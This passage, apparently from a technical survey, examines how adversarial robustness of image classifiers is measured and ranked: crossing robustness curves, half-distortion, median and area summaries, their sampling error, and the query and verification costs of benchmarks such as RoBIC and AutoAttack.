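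Adding a few more budgets doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that the first is more robust at every budget on one list and the second at every budget on the other. Their construction puts all the data on a line, with a wide gap between the two classes. One classifier places its boundary near the left edge of the gap and the other near the right edge, so both label every unaltered point correctly. As the budget grows, attacks succeed on more points of the left-hand class against the first classifier, and on more points of the right-hand class against the second. The points can be placed so that these losses alternate and the more robust classifier changes as often as one likes.

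The theorem shows that curves can alternate like this, but real curves contain thousands of images and are unlikely to do so. Training for a particular budget can produce a related effect, though. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks, trained for an L∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST and on a dataset of clothing pictures, change slope at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the boundary just beyond the chosen budget for many images. Such a network scores well at 0.1, but its accuracy falls quickly at slightly larger budgets, and a single exponential can't describe its curve.

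Two classifiers' curves can also cross in one norm but not in another. Risse and colleagues give an example with two linear classifiers whose L2 curves cross while their L∞ curves do not. Changing the norm rescales each linear classifier's curve by its own factor, which can remove the crossing.

More recent defences also change rank as the perturbation budget changes. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets in each norm and ranked the defences at each budget. Across the budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places in L∞.

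These changes in rank look larger than the differences in accuracy behind them. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, eleven of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences have robust accuracies between 62.2% and 70.4%, so a defence that loses four percentage points can drop five places. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.5 points, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

Some of the reversals are too large for that explanation. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, defence C19 classifies 70.3% of the images correctly and ranks fifth, while C8 classifies 62.2% correctly and ranks fourteenth. But when Scionis and colleagues rank the defences by the area under the curve, C8 is third, with 73.9% of the area under the defence frontier, and C19 is eighth, with 59.5%. C19's curve is higher at 0.5 but has less area under it, so the two curves must cross.

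In L∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of defences that swapped ranks beyond the usual budget, the ImageNet defences I1 and I3. I3 is more accurate at 4/255, by 54.1% to 45.3%, but I1 is more accurate at larger budgets. If this is the only such pair, most of the other L∞ reversals must happen below the usual budget, where clean accuracy still has a strong influence. Ranking by accuracy at the usual L∞ budget is therefore more reliable for stronger attacks than for weaker ones.

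### What the half-distortion, the median and the area can hide

Crossings are a standard argument against fixed budgets, but summaries that need no budget can hide them too. I1 and I3 have similar areas, at 74.1% and 75.0% of the frontier, but I3 leads by almost nine percentage points at the usual budget. I1 makes up most of the difference at larger budgets. C9 and C19 also have similar L2 areas, at 60.4% and 59.5%, but C19 leads by more than 11 points at the usual budget.

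Two hypothetical classifiers can have the same values for all three summaries but very different curves. Each labels ten images and gets two wrong without any perturbation.

| | Classifier T | Classifier U |
|---|---|---|
| Distances of the correct images | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Half-distortion | 0.4 | 0.4 |
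| Median over all images | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Area under the curve | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.7 | 0% | 20% |

The median and the half-distortion don't depend on how far the extreme distances are from the middle, so they don't reflect U's two weak images or its two strong ones. The area depends on every distance, but U's strong images exactly offset its weak ones. If U's two largest distances rose from 0.8 to 0.81, U would have the larger area, even though it would still lose a quarter of its correct answers at a distortion of only 0.1.

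The half-distortion can also rank classifiers wrongly when their curves don't cross. In the earlier example, the classifier that misclassified two extra images had the better half-distortion, 0.5 against 0.4, although its curve was never above the other's. This can't happen with the median or the area, because if one curve is never below another, its median and area are at least as large.

If both curves are exactly exponential, the half-distortion can't rank a classifier below another whose curve is never higher. The classifier whose curve is never lower must have a clean accuracy at least as high and a λ no larger than the other's, so its half-distortion is at least as large. When the curves don't cross, the half-distortion can therefore give the wrong order only if at least one curve departs from the exponential form, and RoBIC's R² can't rule that out.

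If the median and the area rank two classifiers differently, or if robust accuracy at one budget contradicts either ranking, the curves must cross. Agreement among these summaries doesn't rule out a crossing, as T and U show.

### How much of the difference is chance?

Two curves can also appear to differ only because of which images are in the test set. RoBIC uses 1,000 images, and most of its networks classify about 800 of them correctly. The half-distortion is the median distance of those 800 or so images, so it has the sampling error of a median over that many values.

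The standard error of the median of n independent distances is approximately

SE = 1 / (2f(m)√n),

where m is the true median and f(m) is the density there, the share of images per unit of distance. If few images lie near the median, f(m) is small, and adding or removing a few images can move the sample median a long way.

For an exponential distribution, f(m) = λe^(−λm). Half of the images survive at the median, so e^(−λm) = 1/2 and f(m) = λ/2. The standard error is then 1/(λ√n). Dividing by the median, ln 2/λ, gives the relative standard error:

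SE/m = 1 / (ln 2 · √n) ≈ 1.44/√n.

With 800 images, the relative standard error is 5.1%. This figure depends on the shape of the distribution. For a log-normal, the relative standard error is about 1.25σ/√n, which gives 4.4% for σ = 1 and 2.2% for σ = 0.5 at the same sample size.

RoBIC gives half-distortions of 0.12 for SEResNeXt50 and 0.13 for CSPResNeXt50. Under the exponential form, each score has a standard error of about 0.006. If the networks had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.006² + 0.006²), or about 0.009. The observed difference of 0.01 is barely larger, so it could easily be due to chance. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since the unrounded scores could differ by anything from almost 0 to almost 0.02.

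With 800 correctly classified images per network and separate test sets, two half-distortions would have to differ by roughly 14% to be distinguishable at the 5% significance level. Among the 16 white-box scores in RoBIC, no two neighbouring scores below 0.2 differ by that much. The table therefore supports the claim that a network at 0.19 is harder to fool than one at 0.08, but not a strict order among the 14 networks in that range. Separating 0.12 from 0.13 would take about 2,500 correctly classified images per network.

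Using all the distances instead of only the middle of the list could reduce the error. If the distances are exponential, their mean is 1/λ, and multiplying it by ln 2 gives the half-distortion with a relative standard error of 1/√n, or 3.5% with 800 images. But if they aren't exponential, this estimate is wrong, and more images don't correct it. Reading the halfway point off the curve is less precise but doesn't require any particular shape.

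The calculation for separate test sets is too pessimistic for RoBIC, because Maho and colleagues attacked every network on the same 1,000 images. If the sample happens to contain many easy images, both scores rise together and part of the error cancels in the difference. If the two scores have equal standard errors s and a correlation r, the standard error of their difference is

s√(2(1 − r)),

compared with s√2 for separate test sets.

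How much this helps depends on whether both networks are easily fooled on the same images. Bosman and colleagues measured this for every pair of their 12 MNIST networks, using only images that both networks classified correctly. The critical ε values had an average rank correlation of 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. If the two half-distortions had a correlation of 0.39, the standard error of their difference would fall by about a fifth, from 0.009 to 0.007, which is still too large to separate 0.12 from 0.13. A correlation of 0.72 would nearly halve the standard error. These figures are only a rough guide, because the correlation between two medians is usually somewhat weaker than that between the individual distances, and ImageNet networks may differ from MNIST networks in this respect.

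An evaluator who has kept the distances can use the bootstrap to estimate the error of the difference without any of these assumptions and without running new attacks. The evaluator draws 1,000 images at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates both half-distortions on this sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences shows how much the gap between the two networks would vary from one test set to another. Each draw takes an image together with its distances on both networks, so the calculation accounts for the correlation.

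Paired comparisons can help even more at a fixed budget. Suppose two classifiers have robust accuracies of 60% and 58% on the same 1,000 images. If they had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance. On a shared test set, only the images on which the classifiers disagree help to show which is better. Suppose there are 60 of these, with the first classifier right on 40 and the second on 20. If the two were equally robust, each would be right on about 30, give or take 4, so a split of 40 to 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

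If an attack overestimates the distances more on one classifier than on the other, neither a larger test set nor a paired comparison corrects the error.

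## What does each metric cost to compute?

Stronger attacks reduce the error in the measured distances and larger test sets reduce the error due to chance, but both take more computation. The total is a product of three factors:

queries = images × attack runs per image × queries per run.

A run is one attack from one starting point, so a restart or a new target label counts as another run. With 1,000 images, ten runs per image and 1,000 queries per run, an evaluation takes ten million queries for each classifier and norm.

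Researchers with little computing power can cut all three factors. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, reduces the attack steps from 100 to 40 and leaves out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Using 2,500 images instead of 10,000 doubles the standard error, from 0.5 to 1 percentage point at a robust accuracy of 50%. This sampling error can raise or lower the measured accuracy, but shorter runs and fewer attacks can only raise it. According to the paper, that increase should be small, because attacks on vulnerable images often succeed within a few steps and extra steps rarely succeed on robust ones.

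*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) instead increases the number of images to a million, which reduces the standard error to 0.05 points. At that scale, every additional thousand queries per image adds a billion queries in total. The paper therefore introduces a stronger individual attack and uses it to build ensembles that balance strength against computation.

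Query counts are a fair way to compare attacks, but an attack that makes fewer queries can still take longer. In L1 on ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues measured an average of 1,366 queries for APGD and 1,998 for PDPGD, yet APGD took about three times as long. They attribute this to APGD's original code and to the search over budgets that a fixed-budget attack needs to find a minimal distance. APGD's optimality was only slightly higher, at 98.0% compared with 97.3% for PDPGD.

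### Stopping at the first success

A fixed-budget attack can stop as soon as it fools the classifier. If the budget is 0.5 and an image's minimal distance is 0.2, the attack can stop at a successful perturbation of size 0.45, because any success within the budget counts. A minimum-norm attack has to keep shrinking the perturbation towards 0.2. It has no way to confirm that it has reached the minimum, so it usually runs for a set number of steps. In L2 on CIFAR-10, for example, DDN and FMN each used almost all of the 2,000 queries that AttackBench allows.

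The number of queries in a fixed-budget test therefore depends on how many images survive, because AutoAttack runs all four of its attacks only on images that survive the earlier ones. On the 13 held-out defences of Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack at the standard budgets averaged from 192 queries per image, for a defence with 0% robust accuracy in L∞, to 7,006, for one with 71.1% in L2.

Their figures for all 30 defences and three norms lie within about 100 queries of a straight line:

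average queries per image ≈ 195 + 96 × robust accuracy in percentage points.

AutoAttack takes about 200 queries on average for an image it fools and nearly 9,800 for one that survives. Lowering the perturbation budget increases the total number of queries because more images survive.

Faster fixed-budget attacks can shorten these long unsuccessful runs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its attack, BETA, was 5.11 times as fast as AutoAttack on leading RobustBench models, and that AutoAttack's extra time did not produce a better estimate of the models' robustness.

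### What each summary needs from the search

The summaries differ in how much they require the attack to find out about each image.

| Summary | What the search must establish for each image |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at ε | whether the distance is at most ε |
| Median or half-distortion | whether the distance is below or above the halfway point |
| Area under the curve up to E | the distance, or only that it exceeds E |
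| Mean, full area or whole curve | the distance itself |

In the ten-image example, the distances are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 3.0. If the attack stops at 4.0 on the hardest image instead of reaching 3.0, the mean rises from 0.6 to 0.7, while the median and the half-distortion stay the same. The attack can also stop early on the easiest images. Once it has fooled the classifier on the image at 0.1 with a perturbation of size 0.25, reducing that perturbation further doesn't affect the half-distortion of 0.4.

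The difficulty is that the evaluator doesn't know the halfway point in advance. One solution is to test all the correctly classified images at one budget and then drop those that can no longer affect the answer. Here the search is for the fourth-smallest of the eight distances above zero. With an ideal attack, it could go like this:

| Budget | Images tested | Total known to be within the budget | Conclusion |
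|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 | 7 | D½ is at most 1.0; drop the image at 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | D½ is at most 0.5; drop those at 0.6 and 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2 | D½ is above 0.25; drop those at 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 0.375 | 3 | 3 | D½ is above 0.375; drop the one at 0.3 |
| 0.4375 | 2 | 4 | D½ is at most 0.4375 |

Twenty-five tests show that the half-distortion lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. Finding every image's distance to the same precision by repeated halving would take 43 tests, eight of them on the image whose distance is 3.0. Failed tests take most of the queries, and computing only the half-distortion reduces their number from 20 to 9.

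This shortcut has two drawbacks. A real attack may miss a perturbation that exists, and an evaluator who has dropped the image won't discover the mistake. The shortcut also leaves most distances unknown, so the evaluator can't later calculate the mean or draw the whole curve.

RoBIC uses no such shortcut and runs both of its attacks in full on every image, including all 5,000 of SurFree's queries. SurFree had converged within 3,000, but Maho and colleagues kept the higher number to be sure of reaching the best value. This is enough computation to draw a whole curve for each attack, although RoBIC reports only one point from each.

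### Is RoBIC fast?

Maho and colleagues present RoBIC as faster than the other benchmarks available in 2021. They give these average runtimes per ImageNet image on ResNet-50, from which the last column follows:

| Benchmark | Attacks | Result | Time per image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBIC | 1 white-box, 1 black-box | two half-distortions | 43 s | 12 hours |
| RobustBench | 3 white-box, 1 black-box | accuracy at one budget | 48 s | 13 hours |
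| Robust Vision Benchmark | 6 white-box, 5 black-box | median L2 distance | 200 s | 56 hours |
| ADBD | 1 black-box | L∞ distance | 360 s | 100 hours |

For a fifth benchmark, ARES, with 15 attacks, the entry is simply "too long".

RoBIC is only five seconds, or about 10%, faster than RobustBench, and it runs two attacks instead of four. With fewer attacks, RoBIC is more likely to overestimate the distances on some network. But unlike a RobustBench score, it gives a distance for every image and reports white-box and black-box robustness separately.

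RoBIC's speed lead could also disappear under other conditions. Maho and colleagues note that RobustBench's runtime depends heavily on the budget, but they don't give the budget or hardware they used for the timing. The ResNet-50 they timed was probably the adversarially trained version from their results, because they cite the same paper on adversarial training for both. More images survive the attacks on such a network, which makes RobustBench slow. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with the usual budgets, AutoAttack would fool the network on nearly every image early and would probably finish well before RoBIC.

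Most of RoBIC's queries go to the black-box score. BP needs about 100 queries if it runs for the 50 or so iterations that Furon considers sufficient, while SurFree uses 5,000. Computing only the white-box half-distortion would therefore take about a fiftieth of the queries.

RoBIC's speed advantage over the Robust Vision Benchmark and ADBD is much clearer. ADBD uses only one attack but is the slowest of the four, so the number of attacks is a poor predictor of runtime.

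### The price of a whole curve in 2026

The attack ensembles of Scionis and colleagues produce the whole robustness curve with a fixed number of queries per image: 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000, depending on the tier.

The smallest ensemble needs fewer queries than AutoAttack for some classifiers and more for others. For defence C19 in L2, AutoAttack used 7,006 queries per image and measured a robust accuracy of 71.1%. The smallest ensemble used 4,000 queries, found a tighter value of 70.5%, and also gave the rest of the curve. For defence C16 in L∞, AutoAttack needed only 192 queries to establish that robust accuracy at the standard budget was zero. The smallest ensemble used about 21 times as many, which is worthwhile only if the evaluator wants to know how quickly C16's accuracy falls as the perturbation grows.

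AutoAttack can also trace a curve when run at several budgets. At an average robust accuracy of 40%, ten separate runs would take about 40,000 queries per image, according to the straight-line formula. Starting at the largest budget and working down takes far fewer. If the attack fails on an image at a large budget, it should also fail at smaller ones, so the evaluator can drop the image after the first failure. Each image then goes through the long failed run only once, for a total of roughly 11,500 queries per image at most. This is close to the query count of the largest ensemble, but it gives only ten points on the curve.

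Tripling the ensemble's budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raises mean optimality on the held-out defences modestly, from 97.8% to 98.9% in L1, from 98.8% to 99.6% in L2 and from 99.3% to 99.6% in L∞. Most of the extra queries go to more runs of the same attacks. In L2, 7,000 of the 8,000 are used for restarts and for runs aimed at particular wrong labels. The smallest tier may be enough to rank defences, since their order by area was the same at all three tiers in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

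These query counts leave out the work of building the ensembles. To choose the attacks, Scionis and colleagues ran their whole pool on the reference defences. The L0 pool has three attacks, each with one basic run, five restarts and nine runs aimed at wrong labels. With up to 1,000 queries per run, this comes to up to 45,000 queries per image, or 765 million for 1,000 images on each of the 17 defences used to choose the ensemble. That is about as many queries as 64 evaluations of 1,000 images at the 12,000-query tier. People who use the published ensembles don't have to repeat this work, and adding a new attack to the pool requires only that attack's own runs.

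### Rejecting a weak candidate early

The three tiers are nested, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and extend the same run later. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below that of an established defence tested with the full 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new defence and skip the other 8,000 queries.

Scionis and colleagues give the example of C9 and C6 in L∞. C9's curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below C6's after 12,000, so an evaluator can reject C9 with a third of the queries, which saves eight million queries over 1,000 images. If the curves are close or overlap, the evaluator continues to the next tier.

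The rule can only reject a candidate early. A candidate that looks better after 4,000 queries may still end up worse, so accepting it requires the full run. The established defence must complete its full run first, because otherwise its curve could still drop below the candidate's.

The same rule applies to a single score, since more queries can't raise the area, the median or the half-distortion either. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a candidate whose area is already much smaller than its rival's, but only as a supplement to comparing the curves.

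### What exact distances cost

Formal verification takes far more computation than any of these attacks. Bosman and colleagues needed an average of 12.7 verifier calls and 10,162 seconds (2.8 hours) of processor time per MNIST image to find the critical ε on one small network. They capped each call at one hour. A binary search over their 200 perturbation sizes should take at most eight calls, but the verifier sometimes ran out of time or memory, and the search then had to try other sizes.

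Running two verifier calls at once, with different perturbation sizes, can shorten the wait. If the verifier proves the image safe at the larger size, the image is also safe at the smaller size, so the search can cancel the call for the smaller size. If the verifier finds an adversarial perturbation at the smaller size, the search can cancel the call for the larger one. This reduced the average wait per image from 2.7 to 1.9 hours but increased processor time to 3.5 hours per image, or about 350 hours per network for 100 images.

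Verifying minimal distances takes an especially large amount of computation because verifier calls are hardest just below and just above the critical ε, and a search for that value has to make such calls for every image. A test at one fixed budget makes them only for images whose critical ε is near that budget. The half-distortion should need more computation than the fixed-budget test but less than minimal distances, since a search for it can drop images whose critical ε is far from the halfway point.

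The computation also takes longer for more robust networks. For one MNIST architecture, adversarial training multiplied the number of calls that timed out by 59 or 69, depending on the training method. On the CIFAR-10 networks, many images remained unsolved even with a graphics processor and an hour per call.

Newer verifiers are faster, but they mostly test fixed perturbation budgets. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) groups images for which the network performs similar computations and verifies each group together. This cut the average analysis time from 13 hours to 5. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies robustness to changes in a few pixels, with a limit of 30 minutes per case, or an hour for the largest network. It solved 99.8% of the cases with up to three changed pixels and 86.6% of those with up to five.
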